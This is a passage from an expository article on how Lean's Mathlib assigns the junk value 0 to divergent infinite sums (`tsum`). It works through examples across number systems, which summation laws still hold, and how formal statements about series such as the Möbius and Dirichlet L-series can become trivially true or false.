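If the second series had a sum q in ℚ, its finite sums would also tend to q in ℝ, and e would be rational. Since e is irrational, the series is not summable in ℚ and `tsum` returns 0, even though its absolute values sum to e in ℝ. According to Mathlib's comments on `norm_tsum_le_tsum_norm`, the triangle inequality for infinite sums, a series with summable norms may fail to be summable if the space is not complete. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … sums to 2 in both ℚ and ℝ because its limit is rational.

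Every function into the extended non-negative reals, written ℝ≥0∞ in Lean, is summable. This type consists of the non-negative real numbers and a largest element ∞. The neighbourhoods of ∞ are the sets that contain everything above some finite bound, so sums that grow past every finite bound converge to ∞ in the ordinary sense. Adding indices never decreases a finite sum, and the finite sums always have a least upper bound, which is the infinite sum. Mathlib's *Infinite sum or product in an order* describes this test by least upper bounds and names ℝ≥0 and ℝ≥0∞ as places to use it.

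In ℝ≥0∞, the harmonic series sums to ∞. In ℝ≥0, the non-negative reals without ∞, its finite sums have no upper bound, so `∑'` returns 0, as it does in ℝ. A `∑'` in ℝ≥0∞ is never a junk value, and it equals 0 only if every term is 0. But ℝ≥0∞ has no negative numbers, so it doesn't help with the alternating series.

The value of `tsum` for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … depends on the type. In ℝ it is 0 because the finite sums have no limit, whereas in ℝ≥0∞ it is ∞. In ℕ it is also 0, because ℕ has the discrete topology and a series of natural numbers is therefore summable only if all but finitely many terms are zero.

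In the 2-adic numbers, ℚ_[2] in Lean, the series ∑ 2ⁿ converges to −1. The 2-adic numbers also contain the rationals, but their norm depends on divisibility by 2. An integer has norm at most 2⁻ᴺ if 2ᴺ divides it, so the terms 2ⁿ become small. The first N terms add up to 2ᴺ − 1, and all later terms are multiples of 2ᴺ. The sum over any finite set of indices that includes the first N therefore differs from −1 by a multiple of 2ᴺ, so it lies within 2⁻ᴺ of −1.

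Mathlib's commit "feat(*): a few more tests for `summable`, docstrings" added the theorem that a geometric series in a normed field is summable if and only if its ratio has norm less than 1. The norm of 2 is 2 in ℝ and 1/2 in ℚ_[2], so the series ∑ 2ⁿ is summable only in ℚ_[2]. A summable geometric series with ratio r has sum 1/(1 − r), so the sum in ℚ_[2] is −1.

| Terms | Codomain | Summable | Value of `∑'` | Mathlib lemma |
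|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n + 1) | ℝ | no | 0 | `Real.not_summable_one_div_natCast` |
| 1/(n + 1) | ℝ≥0 | no | 0 | `NNReal.summable_coe`, which reduces it to ℝ |
| 1/(n + 1) | ℝ≥0∞ | yes | ∞ | `hasSum_of_isLUB` |
| 1/n! | ℝ | yes | e | `Real.summable_pow_div_factorial` |
| 1/n! | ℚ | no | 0 | `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable`, given that e is irrational |
| 2ⁿ | ℝ | no | 0 | `summable_geometric_iff_norm_lt_one` |
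| 2ⁿ | ℝ≥0∞ | yes | ∞ | `ENNReal.tsum_geometric` |
| 2ⁿ | ℚ_[2] | yes | −1 | `tsum_geometric_of_norm_lt_one` |

The lemma in the first row concerns 1/n with n starting at 0. In ℝ, Mathlib sets 1/0 = 0, so the extra term does not affect summability. In ℝ≥0∞, it sets 1/0 = ∞, which makes the whole sum infinite. The sum of 1/n² over ℕ is therefore π²/6 in ℝ and ∞ in ℝ≥0∞, although the two formulas differ only in the type annotation.

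Over the 2-adic numbers, a series can also be summable without converging absolutely, even in dimension one. One such series contains 1 once, 2 twice, 4 four times, and in general 2ᵏ copies of 2ᵏ. Each copy of 2ᵏ has norm 2⁻ᵏ, so every group contributes 1 to the sum of the norms, which is infinite. But any finite sum of multiples of 2ᴺ is also a multiple of 2ᴺ and has norm at most 2⁻ᴺ, so the criterion holds and the series is summable. Its sum is 1 + 4 + 16 + … = 1/(1 − 4) = −1/3.

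## Which laws of summation survive the zero value

Lean allows calculations with `∑'` whether or not the series has a sum, so anyone rewriting such an expression needs to know which rules still hold. Mathlib states some rules for every function `f` and others only for summable `f`. One can usually predict which by checking whether the rule holds when `f` is not summable and its `∑'` is 0. The examples below are series of real numbers unless another codomain is given.

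### Rules that hold for every series

For a real number a, the scaling rule equates `∑' n, a * f n` with `a * ∑' n, f n`. If f is summable, this is the familiar theorem about limits. Suppose instead that f is not summable and a ≠ 0. Then a·f is not summable either, because multiplying its terms by 1/a would give f back and make f summable. The left side is therefore 0, and the right side is a · 0, which is also 0. In Lean:

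```
example (f : ℕ → ℝ) (a : ℝ) (ha : a ≠ 0) :
    ∑' n, a * f n = a * ∑' n, f n := by
  by_cases hf : Summable f
  · exact hf.tsum_mul_left a
  · have hg : ¬Summable (fun n ↦ a * f n) :=
      fun h ↦ hf ((summable_mul_left_iff ha).mp h)
    have h₁ : ∑' n, a * f n = 0 := tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable hg
    have h₂ : ∑' n, f n = 0 := tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable hf
    rw [h₁, h₂, mul_zero]
```

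In the remaining case, a = 0, both sides are 0 for any f. Mathlib combines the cases in `tsum_mul_left`, which covers every division ring with a suitable topology. A division ring is a ring in which every nonzero element has an inverse. The Lean 3 library had only versions that assumed summability until urkud added versions without that assumption in *chore(topology/algebra/infinite_sum): refactor tsum_mul_left/right*.

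The argument works because multiplication by a sends 0 to 0 and has an inverse that preserves summability. Negation has both properties, so Mathlib states `tsum_neg` without a hypothesis on f. The same is true of complex conjugation, which Mathlib covers with `tsum_star`, and of any continuous linear map with a continuous inverse, such as a rotation of the plane.

Reindexing by a bijection also works for every f, because a permuted series is summable exactly when the original is, and then has the same sum. Mathlib relies on this in `automorphize`. In the simplest case, `automorphize` turns a function f on the real numbers into a periodic function by summing f(x + n) over all integers n. The result is the same at x and x + 1 because replacing x with x + 1 only permutes the terms. Since reindexing needs no summability hypothesis, the construction doesn't need one either. Wherever the terms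 are not summable, the periodic function is 0.

The tails f i + f (i + 1) + … of a convergent series tend to 0 as i grows. Mathlib proves this for every f, summable or not, under the name `tendsto_sum_nat_add`, with a comment that the lemma needs no summability assumption, “as otherwise all sums are zero”. For example, dropping finitely many terms doesn't change whether a real series is summable, so no tail of the harmonic series is summable, and `∑'` returns 0 for each of them. The lemma therefore can't serve as a test for convergence. The rule that the terms f n tend to 0 does require summability, because the terms of 1 + 1 + 1 + … stay at 1 even though `∑'` returns 0 for the series.

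Mathlib's `tsum_const` equates the sum of a constant a over an index type β with `Nat.card β • a`, which is a times the number of elements when β is finite. The equation also holds for infinite β, because `Nat.card β` and the `∑'` of a nonzero constant over β both happen to have the junk value 0.

Some inequalities survive because 0 satisfies them. If every term is at least 0, so is the `∑'`, and the same holds for "at most 0". If all finite sums are at most c, so is the `∑'`. Mathlib's lemmas sometimes assume more than these rules need. Its version of the last rule, `tsum_le_of_sum_le'`, assumes 0 ≤ c instead of summability, although 0 ≤ c already follows from the sum over the empty set. A similar lemma for the partial sums of a series over ℕ assumes summability, but it would be true without that assumption because the partial sum with no terms is 0.

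### Adding series and splitting off terms

Additivity fails. Take the series with terms 1/(n + 1) and −1/(n + 2). Neither is summable, so their `∑'` values add up to 0 + 0. Adding the series term by term gives

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)),

and the first N of these terms sum to 1 − 1/(N + 1), since everything in between cancels. The terms are positive, so the new series is summable, and its sum is 1. Accordingly, Mathlib's rule for differences, `tsum_sub`, asks for a proof that each of the two series is summable.

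Additivity can also fail when only one of the series is summable. The termwise sum is then not summable, because if it were, subtracting the summable series would make the other summable too. For example, with terms 1/2ⁿ and 1, the `∑'` of the termwise sum is 0, but the separate values add up to 2 + 0 = 2.

No other default could restore additivity while preserving the reindexing law. Suppose some rule T assigns a real number to every real sequence, gives finite sums their ordinary values, and satisfies both laws. Let u have a 1 at every even index and 0 elsewhere, and let v be u with an extra 1 at index 1. Both sequences contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so some bijection of ℕ turns one into the other, and T(u) = T(v). But v is u plus a sequence whose only nonzero term is 1, so additivity gives T(v) = T(u) + 1, a contradiction.

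The rule that a sum equals its first term plus the sum of the rest can fail when the series is not summable. For the harmonic series, it would give 0 = 1 + 0. In general, if f is not summable then neither is its tail, so the rule becomes 0 = f 0 + 0, which is true exactly when the first term is zero, as in 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + …. No other real default would fix this, because the value S of 1 + 1 + 1 + … would have to satisfy S = 1 + S. No real number does, although ∞ works in ℝ≥0∞. Mathlib therefore requires summability in `tsum_eq_zero_add` and in the version that splits off the first k terms.

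A proof can add that hypothesis to a statement that doesn't need it. Liesenfeld (2025), in *index shift in tsum*, asked for a lemma, for every real f, that replaces the terms of f before index n by zeros and equates the resulting `∑'` with `∑' k, f (k + n)`. Jireh Loreaux's proof splits off the first n terms, which are all zero, and so it assumes that f is summable. The equation is true for every f, because the series on the left is the series on the right with n zeros in front. By the reindexing theorem for injective maps, either both series have the same sum or both get the value 0.

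When Liesenfeld tried the same proof in ℝ≥0∞, Lean timed out. Etienne Marion pointed out that the splitting lemma requires a codomain with subtraction, and named a variant that doesn't. The variant instead assumes that the shifted series is summable, which is always true in ℝ≥0∞, so the final version has no hypothesis on f.

### Comparing series

Every term 1/(n + 1)² is at most 1/(n + 1), because (n + 1)² is at least n + 1. The series of 1/(n + 1) is not summable, so its `tsum` is 0, and comparing the sums would give π²/6 ≤ 0. Mathlib's comparison rule, `Summable.tsum_le_tsum`, therefore requires both series to be summable.

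If the terms are non-negative, comparing two sums term by term requires only that the larger series be summable, because the smaller one is then summable too. With negative terms, the smaller series may not be summable even when the larger one is. For example, −1 ≤ −1/2ⁿ for every n ≥ 0, but `tsum` returns 0 for the series of −1s, which is not summable, and −2 for the series of −1/2ⁿ, so the inequality fails for the sums.

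Because `∑'` returns 0 for a series that is not summable, a finite sum of non-negative terms can exceed the `∑'` of the whole series. For example, the first term of the harmonic series is 1, but its `∑'` is 0. A calculation that bounds a `∑'` from below by its first few terms must therefore include a proof that the series is summable.

### When an operation has no inverse

The scaling rule depends on dividing by a, so it can fail in a ring where some nonzero elements have no inverse. One such element is (1, 0) in ℝ × ℝ, where addition and multiplication are coordinate by coordinate. The series with terms (1/2ⁿ, 1) is not summable because its second coordinates add up without bound, so its `∑'` is (0, 0). Multiplying each term by (1, 0) gives the series with terms (1/2ⁿ, 0), which has sum (2, 0), but multiplying the original `∑'` by (1, 0) gives (0, 0).

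A continuous linear map without an inverse can turn a series that is not summable into one that is. For example, the complex series with terms 1/2ⁿ + i is not summable, so the real part of its `∑'` is 0, but the real parts of its terms sum to 2. Mathlib therefore requires summability to exchange `∑'` with a continuous linear map, unless the map has a continuous linear inverse.

Readers are more likely to meet this with series of functions. The functions x ↦ xⁿ from ℝ to ℝ are not summable in the topology of pointwise convergence, because they are not summable at x = 2. Their `∑'` is therefore the zero function, whose value at 1/2 is 0, even though the series of numbers (1/2)ⁿ has sum 2. The lemma `tsum_apply`, which moves evaluation inside the sum, cannot be used here because it assumes that the series of functions is summable.

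### Products and double sums

Under Mathlib's rule for general rings, the product of the sums of f and g equals the sum of f i · g j over all pairs (i, j) if f, g, and the function on pairs are all summable. According to Mathlib's documentation, the third condition does not follow from the first two in general.

For real series it does follow, since they converge absolutely. The rule for pairs then holds for all f and g, summable or not. If f is not summable, the left side is 0. If every g j is zero, the right side is 0 too. Otherwise, pick a j with g j nonzero. If the function on pairs were summable, its restriction to that j, with terms f i · g j, would be too, and dividing by g j would make f summable. So the function on pairs is not summable, and the right side is again 0.

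The product rule can fail when we group the pairs by i + j, as the Cauchy product does. Let f be 1, −1, 0, 0, … and let g be 1, 1, 1, …. The first term of their Cauchy product is 1 and every later term is 1 − 1 = 0, so it sums to 1. But f sums to 0, and the `∑'` of g is 0 because g is not summable, so the product of the two values is 0. Grouping cancels the terms that kept the function on pairs from being summable.

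Grouping by rows and by columns can even lead to two different sums, neither of them junk. Put 1 on the diagonal of an infinite array, −1 just below it, and 0 everywhere else:

```
 1   0   0   0  …
-1   1   0   0  …
 0  -1   1   0  …
 0   0  -1   1  …
```

The top row sums to 1 and every other row to 0, so adding row by row gives 1. Each column contains one 1 and one −1, so adding column by column gives 0. All these sums have only finitely many nonzero terms, so the default value does not affect them. But the array is not summable over all pairs, because infinitely many entries have absolute value 1, so `∑'` over pairs returns 0. This matches the total by columns only by coincidence. If we change the top left entry from 1 to 2, the totals become 2 by rows and 1 by columns, and the `∑'` over pairs is still 0.

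Mathlib allows the exchange of two sums if the function on pairs is summable, which is also the condition in the corresponding textbook theorem. The double series that number theorists use for E₂, a function from the theory of modular forms, violates this condition. David Loeffler pointed out in *Conditionally convergent series*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server (Lee, 2024), that E₂ is interesting because taking the two limits in the opposite order gives a different value.

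Textbooks swap the order of summation for non-negative terms without any condition, because by Tonelli's theorem the totals by rows and by columns are equal if ∞ is allowed as a value. `∑'` obeys this theorem in ℝ≥0∞ but not in ℝ. Let the top row of an array be 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, the next row 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, and all other rows zero. In ℝ, the top row is not summable and counts as 0, so the total by rows is 0 + 2 = 2. Column n, counting from 0, has a finite sum of at least 1/(n + 1), so the series of column sums is not summable and the total by columns is 0. In ℝ≥0∞ both totals are ∞.

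### The dispute over the default value

The argument for the convention is that users can apply rules such as scaling and reindexing without checking a side condition each time. Sébastien Gouëzel, a mathematician who contributes to Mathlib, gave an example with integrals in a chat discussion in January 2023. Mathlib's change of variables formula doesn't require users to check that the function is integrable, because if it isn't, both sides equal the junk value 0. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, replied that the canonical example is (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which remains true for c = 0.

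The alternative, familiar from Loreaux's exercise with division, is to require a proof of summability for every sum. According to *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025), a paper on a theorem of quantum information theory, earlier versions of Lean required a similar proof for division, and users now generally prefer junk values. A contributor to *Adventures in Formalization 4*, a discussion on the Foundations of Mathematics (FOM) mailing list, asked whether the result of such an operation can depend on which proof one supplies. In Lean it cannot, because any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. But anyone who rewrites the terms of the series must still provide a matching proof for the new terms.

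Critics object that junk values save the writer work but make statements harder to check. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) grants that they shorten proofs, but warns that they make it easy to state a weaker result than intended, and that a reviewer has to know the junk value of every function in a statement. Its example is `Module.finrank`, the dimension of a vector space as a natural number, which is 0 for every infinite-dimensional space. Because of that 0, a lemma meant to cover such spaces had a hypothesis that none of them could satisfy. Similarly, the reader can't tell from `∑'` alone whether a sum exists. *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem* (2014) describes a similar function in the proof assistant Isabelle, and adds that one typically also wants to know that the series is summable, since otherwise the value “may be meaningless”.

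Reviewers can't be assumed to know what values Mathlib gives to divergent sums and products. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a paper on an AI prover, includes instructions for a language model that judges formal statements, and these state explicitly that a divergent `∑'` equals 0 and a divergent `∏'` equals 1.

Defenders can reply that junk values inside a proof do no harm, because the kernel checks every step. The paper on Stein's lemma makes this point with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement contains only whole numbers, addition and powers. Its meaning doesn't depend on any junk value, even if a proof uses many integrals and divisions. This is a good answer for theorems of that kind, but not for a theorem about the value of a series, because its statement contains `∑'`.

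Opinions also differ on whether anyone should rely on the default being 0. Buzzard wrote in June 2023 that one should never rely on a specific junk value, since mathematicians shouldn't be applying the function to those inputs at all. In the same discussion, another participant called 0 the perfect junk value for the size of an infinite group, because most results about sizes in group theory involve only multiplication and divisibility. For sums, Mathlib does rely on the 0. If f is not summable then neither is −f, so a fixed default c can satisfy the negation rule only if c = −c, which in the real numbers means c = 0.

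Lee considered changing `tsum` to return the textbook value for conditionally convergent series as well. He decided against it, partly because existing theorems depend on the junk value. For example, reindexing would no longer preserve the value of `tsum`, because the alternating harmonic series and its rearrangement with half the sum would get different values.

On balance, the convention seems right for proofs, where each unnecessary hypothesis adds work and the kernel rejects a proof that lacks a necessary one. The critics are right about statements, because the kernel cannot check whether a statement has its intended meaning. The two positions are compatible in practice. AutoIP, the formalization project behind *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, still uses Mathlib's functions, but its statements include hypotheses that exclude their junk values, and it aims to define its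 own functions only where they make sense.

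## Series statements that become false or trivially true

Some statements about a series need no extra hypothesis to exclude the junk value. If Lean accepts a proof of `∑' n, f n = c` for a number c other than 0, then f is summable with sum c. For if f were not summable, the left side would be 0, and so would c. So f is summable, and `Summable.hasSum` gives `HasSum f (∑' n, f n)`, which is `HasSum f c`. In Lean:

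```
example {f : ℕ → ℝ} {c : ℝ} (h : ∑' n, f n = c) (hc : c ≠ 0) :
    HasSum f c := by
  have hf : Summable f := by
    by_contra hn
    exact hc (h.symm.trans (tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable hn))
  rw [← h]
  exact hf.hasSum
```

For real terms, `HasSum f c` implies that the series converges absolutely and its partial sums tend to c. A proved `tsum` equation with a non-zero right side therefore implies the textbook equation, since `tsum` would be zero if the series were not summable. The converse fails for conditionally convergent series, so the textbook equation between the alternating harmonic series and log 2 is false in Lean.

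If c contains a variable, it has to be non-zero at the value in question. Take the formula for the geometric series:

```
∑' n : ℕ, r ^ n = (1 - r)⁻¹
```

The equation `∑' n : ℕ, r ^ n = (1 - r)⁻¹` holds for |r| < 1, but it also holds for r = 1. In that case the left side is the `∑'` of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is 0, and the right side is the inverse of 0, which Mathlib also defines as 0. For every other real r with |r| ≥ 1, the left side is still 0 but the right side is not, so the equation is false. A proof of the equation for some r therefore does not show that |r| < 1.

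The lemma also applies to only one `∑'` at a time. The earlier array, with the harmonic series in its top row, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … in the second and zeros below, satisfies `∑' i, ∑' j, a i j = 2`. The lemma implies that the series of row totals is summable, but the top row itself is not.

### Replacing the sum by 0

The proof of the lemma uses only that 0 ≠ c, so it works for any other property that 0 lacks. For example, a proof of `0.69 < ∑' n, f n` also shows that f is summable. If 0 has the property, then so does the `∑'` of every series that is not summable. For such a series, a statement about the `∑'` is therefore equivalent to the same statement with the `∑'` replaced by 0.

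| Statement | Truth value if f is not summable |
|---|---|
| `∑' n, f n = c`, where c ≠ 0 | false |
| `∑' n, f n = 0` | true |
| `∑' n, f n = ∑' n, g n`, where g is not summable either | true |
| `∑' n, f n ≤ c`, where c ≥ 0 | true |
| `∃ s, ∑' n, f n = s` | true |
| `∑' n, f n ≠ 0` | false |
| `0 < ∑' n, f n` | false |
| `Irrational (∑' n, f n)` | false |

A true entry in the second column means that Lean will accept a proof unrelated to the value of the series. In a December 2024 thread on the Lean chat server, Gouëzel gave 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/3 + … as an example of a series that is not summable. Its partial sums are 1, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/3, 0, …, so the textbook sum is 0. The `∑'` is also 0, but only because the terms are not summable. The formal equation is true and matches the textbook one, but it does not imply that the partial sums tend to 0.

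A false equation between two infinite sums can become a theorem in Lean. The alternating harmonic series has twice the sum of its rearrangement with one positive term to every two negative ones, but the two `∑'` expressions are equal in Lean because both are 0. If one side of an equation between two `∑'` expressions is known to be non-zero, so is the other, and the lemma then shows that both series are summable.

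An equation between a sum and a product can become false when both diverge, because `∑'` defaults to 0 and `∏'` defaults to 1. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) list Euler's product formula among the theorems they added to Mathlib. The formula says that the sum of 1/nˢ over the positive integers equals the product of 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) over the primes, and it holds when the real part of s is greater than 1. At s = 1, both the finite sums and the finite products grow without bound, which is sometimes written as ∞ = ∞. Written with `∑'` and `∏'`, the equation at s = 1 becomes 0 = 1.

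Upper bounds are easy to overlook because they don't look like claims about 0. Lean accepts a proof that the `∑'` of the harmonic series is at most 1, although the first two terms add up to 1.5. In a textbook, an upper bound for a series of positive terms normally includes the claim that the series converges, which is often the main point. An estimate of the form `|∑' n, f n - c| ≤ ε` is safer. If the series is not summable, the estimate holds exactly when `|c| ≤ ε`, so a proof of it with `ε < |c|` also proves that the series is summable.

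Someone who wants to state that a series has a sum might write that some number s is equal to it. This is true of every function f, and the proof consists of naming the left side as the number:

```
example (f : ℕ → ℝ) : ∃ s, ∑' n, f n = s := ⟨_, rfl⟩
```

The statement that a series converges is `∃ s, HasSum f s`, which is the definition of `Summable f`. The statement `∃ C, ∑' n, f n ≤ C` is trivially true in the real numbers, because taking `C` to be `∑' n, f n` satisfies it even when `f` is not summable.

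The entries marked "false" in the table cause a different problem. The alternating harmonic series converges to log 2, which is irrational, but its `∑'` is 0, so the statement that its `∑'` is irrational is false. People can spend a long time trying to prove a false statement like this, and may mistake a formal disproof of it for a refutation of the original claim, but they can't come to believe a false theorem this way.

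In a hypothesis, the roles are reversed. A textbook theorem states that if non-negative numbers have sum 0, all of them are 0. A direct translation is:

```
(∀ n, 0 ≤ f n) → ∑' n, f n = 0 → ∀ n, f n = 0
```

For real-valued f this is false, because the terms 1/(n + 1) satisfy both hypotheses and none of them is 0. The hypothesis `∑' n, p n = 1`, meaning that the probabilities p n add up to 1, does not have this problem, because the lemma gives `HasSum p 1`. But if we weaken it to `∑' n, p n ≤ 1`, the constant function with value 2 satisfies it, so we can no longer deduce that each p n is at most 1.

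The Riemann hypothesis has a version that shows how much can depend on such a hypothesis. The series

η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …

converges when the real part of s is positive, and as Loeffler and Stoll note, its sum is (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(s). The first factor is not 0 when the real part of s lies strictly between 0 and 1, so η and ζ have the same zeros there. The Riemann hypothesis therefore says that every zero of η in this strip has real part 1/2. Gomes and Kontorovich formalized an equivalent of the hypothesis through η in 2020. Such a statement has to use the limit of the partial sums. In the strip the series converges only conditionally, so with `∑'` in place of the limit, every s in the strip would be a zero, and s = 1/4 would be a counterexample.

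The junk value of Mathlib's zeta function at s = 1 also posed a real danger. Loeffler and Stoll recount that Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude that point, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the omission before anyone had worked out the value.

### The Möbius series

The Möbius function μ has the value 1 at n = 1. For larger n, μ(n) is 0 if the square of some prime divides n. Otherwise n is a product of different primes, and μ(n) is 1 if their number is even and −1 if it is odd. The series with terms μ(n)/n begins

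1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/5 + 1/6 − 1/7 + 1/10 − …

and its sum is 0. Hans von Mangoldt proved this in 1897. A year earlier Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin had proved the prime number theorem, which states that the number of primes up to X is asymptotically X/log X. Edmund Landau later showed that each of the two results follows from the other by elementary arguments, so the equation Σ μ(n)/n = 0 has the full strength of the prime number theorem.

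All of that strength lies in the convergence, which is hard to prove. Once convergence is known, it is easy to show that the sum is 0. For s > 1, Euler's formula gives 1/ζ(s) as the product of the factors 1 − 1/pˢ over all primes p. Multiplying out gives one term for every product of different primes, with a sign that depends on the number of primes, so 1/ζ(s) is the sum of μ(n)/nˢ. As s decreases to 1, ζ(s) tends to infinity, so 1/ζ(s) tends to 0. If the series converges at s = 1, its sum equals this limit by a standard theorem on limits of such series (a relative of Abel's theorem on power series).

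In Lean the equation reads:

```
∑' n : ℕ, (ArithmeticFunction.moebius n : ℝ) / n = 0
```

The statement `∑' n, μ(n)/n = 0` is true, and its proof needs only the divergence of the series of prime reciprocals, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …. If the terms μ(n)/n were summable, the terms at the primes would be too, because any selection of terms from a summable real series is summable. But the terms at the primes are −1/2, −1/3, −1/5, …, which are not summable, so the `∑'` is 0 by default.

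*On the series of prime reciprocals* proves by contradiction that the sum of the reciprocals of the primes diverges. If the series converged, the reciprocals of all primes after the k-th would add up to less than 1/2 for some k. Let Q be the product of the first k primes. None of these primes divides 1 + Q, 1 + 2Q, 1 + 3Q, …, so all the prime factors of these numbers come after the k-th prime. If 1 + iQ has j prime factors, then 1/(1 + iQ) is a term in the expansion of the j-th power of the remaining sum of reciprocals. The numbers 1/(1 + iQ) therefore add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, however many of them we take. But 1 + iQ is at most 2iQ, so their sum is at least 1/(2Q) times a partial sum of the harmonic series, which grows without bound. Mathlib contains this result as `Nat.Primes.not_summable_one_div`.

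There is a companion equation, Σ μ(n) log n / n = −1. Its value also comes from the behaviour near s = 1. Differentiating μ(n)/nˢ with respect to s gives −μ(n) log n / nˢ, and 1/ζ(s) has derivative 1 at s = 1, because ζ(s) behaves like 1/(s − 1) there. This equation is at least as deep as the first one. If its series converges, then it still converges after we divide each term from n = 2 onwards by log n, by Abel's test, and the result is the Möbius series without its first term. The Lean version is:

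```
∑' n : ℕ, (ArithmeticFunction.moebius n : ℝ) * Real.log n / n = -1
```

This is false. At a prime p ≥ 3, the term has absolute value log p / p, which is more than 1/p, so the terms are not summable and the left side is 0.

Two theorems about primes, similar in kind and depth, thus become one statement with a short proof and another with a short disproof. The formal equation with the short proof doesn't imply that the partial sums of μ(n)/n tend to 0, so Landau's argument can't derive the prime number theorem from it. Formalizing the prime number theorem in Lean took real work. Loeffler and Stoll reported in March 2025 that a project led by Kontorovich and Terence Tao had recently done it using the Wiener–Ikehara theorem, and they hoped to see the proof merged into Mathlib.

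### Dirichlet L-series at 1

Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions states that if a and N have no common factor, infinitely many primes leave remainder a when divided by N. Its proof depends on certain series having nonzero sums.

For N = 4, the series uses the function χ that is 1 at the numbers 1, 5, 9, …, −1 at 3, 7, 11, …, and 0 at the even numbers. This is a Dirichlet character, a function that respects multiplication and depends only on the remainder modulo N. Its L-series is

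L(s, χ) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

and at s = 1 this is Leibniz's series for π/4. As s decreases to 1, L(s, χ) tends to π/4. Since this is not 0, the logarithm of L(s, χ) stays bounded. Up to a bounded error, that logarithm is the sum of χ(p)/pˢ over the primes. The sum of 1/pˢ without the signs grows without bound. Adding the two sums leaves twice the contribution of the primes with remainder 1, and subtracting them leaves twice that of the primes with remainder 3, apart from the prime 2. Both contributions are therefore unbounded, so there are infinitely many primes of each kind.

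If we write L(1, χ) as a `∑'`, the middle step of this argument is false. The absolute values of the terms in Leibniz's series are 1, 1/3, 1/5, …, and their sum diverges. The series is therefore not summable, so its `∑'` is 0 and Lean accepts a proof that L(1, χ) = 0. The same happens for general N, because the terms at s = 1 have absolute value 1/n for every n coprime to N, and the sum of these also diverges.

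Mathlib handles this by defining the series separately from the function. The series is `LSeries f s`, which Mathlib's *L-series* defines as the sum of f(n)/nˢ over positive n, with the term at n = 0 set to 0. `LSeries f s` is an ordinary `∑'`, so it is 0 wherever the series does not converge absolutely. The proposition `LSeriesSummable f s` states that the series converges absolutely at s.

In a chat thread of February 2024, Kontorovich wondered whether the sum could include n = 0 and rely on Mathlib's convention 1/0 = 0. The extra term would then be 0 except at s = 0, where 0⁰ = 1 makes it 1. He observed that the zeta function's series at s = 0, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is not summable, so its value would be 0 with or without the extra term, and called this "a kind of magic". But the extra term does matter for some other choices of f. If f is 1 at 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, the sum at s = 0 has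 only finitely many non-zero terms, and including n = 0 would change it from 1 to 2. Mathlib's definition avoids the problem by ignoring f(0).

For each f there is an extended real number such that the series converges absolutely when the real part of s is larger and does not when it is smaller. Mathlib's *Convergence of L-series* calls this number the abscissa of absolute convergence. The page's introduction mentions only convergence, but the definition uses `LSeriesSummable`. For the character χ modulo 4, the series converges at least conditionally when the real part of s is positive, but Mathlib's *L-series of Dirichlet characters and arithmetic functions* gives 1 as the abscissa of absolute convergence for every Dirichlet character. The series also does not converge absolutely when the real part of s is exactly 1. As a function of real s, `LSeries` for χ is therefore close to π/4 ≈ 0.785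 just above 1 and drops to 0 at s = 1.

`DirichletCharacter.LFunction` is the function that number theorists mean by L(s, χ). When the real part of s is greater than 1, one can group the terms of the series by their remainder modulo N. The terms with remainder k add up to a multiple of a Hurwitz zeta function, which is a sum of powers 1/(n + k/N)ˢ. Loeffler and Stoll extend the Hurwitz zeta functions beyond that region through integrals of theta functions and combine finitely many of them to get L(s, χ), so the construction does not use the series at s = 1. The result agrees with `LSeries` when the real part of s is greater than 1, and they prove that it is nonzero when the real part is at least 1. So for the character modulo 4, L(1, χ) ≠ 0 is a theorem about `LFunction`, but the same formula with `LSeries` is false. At s = 0, `LFunction` has the value 1/2, while `LSeries` returns 0 for 1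 − 1 + 1 − ….

A theorem about the continued function at 1 does not automatically imply anything about the partial sums of the series there. Loeffler and Stoll's method for computing special values requires Fourier series with absolutely summable coefficients. The coefficients for Leibniz's formula have size 1/(2πn), which is too large for absolute summability, so the formula is not a special case of their results. Mathlib states the formula as a limit of partial sums, `Real.tendsto_sum_pi_div_four`, but the proof does not seem to generalize to other characters. Loeffler and Stoll suggest extending Mathlib's Fourier theory to conditionally convergent series as a future project.

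### `Summable` as a translation of "converges"

People who know about the junk value often avoid `∑'` and write `Summable f` for "the series converges". This is right for non-negative terms, but for terms of mixed sign `Summable f` is a stronger claim than convergence. In the thread with Gouëzel's example, Xavier Roblot had asked how to prove that a real sequence is summable if its sums over intervals of indices tend to 0. That condition is Cauchy's criterion, which is equivalent to convergence in the textbook sense. Gouëzel's series satisfies it without being summable, and Roblot replied that this might be a problem for what he wanted to prove.

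A proof of `Summable f` shows that the series converges in any order, but a disproof does not show that it diverges, so a theorem that assumes `¬Summable f` in place of divergence may be false. A common exercise is to find the real x for which the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … converges. The answer is −1 ≤ x < 1. If the exercise is formalized with `Summable`, −1 is excluded because the series there is the alternating harmonic series with its signs reversed, which converges only conditionally, and a prover could formally refute the correct answer.

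With an open problem, the same translation can replace a hard question by an easy one. Paul Erdős asked whether the series with terms (−1)ⁿ n/pₙ converges, where pₙ is the n-th prime. It begins

−1/2 + 2/3 − 3/5 + 4/7 − 5/11 + 6/13 − …

The prime number theorem implies that pₙ is roughly n log n, so the terms have size about 1/log n and tend to 0 slowly. Tao (2023) reports in *The convergence of an alternating series of Erdős* that the partial sums appear to settle near −0.052161.

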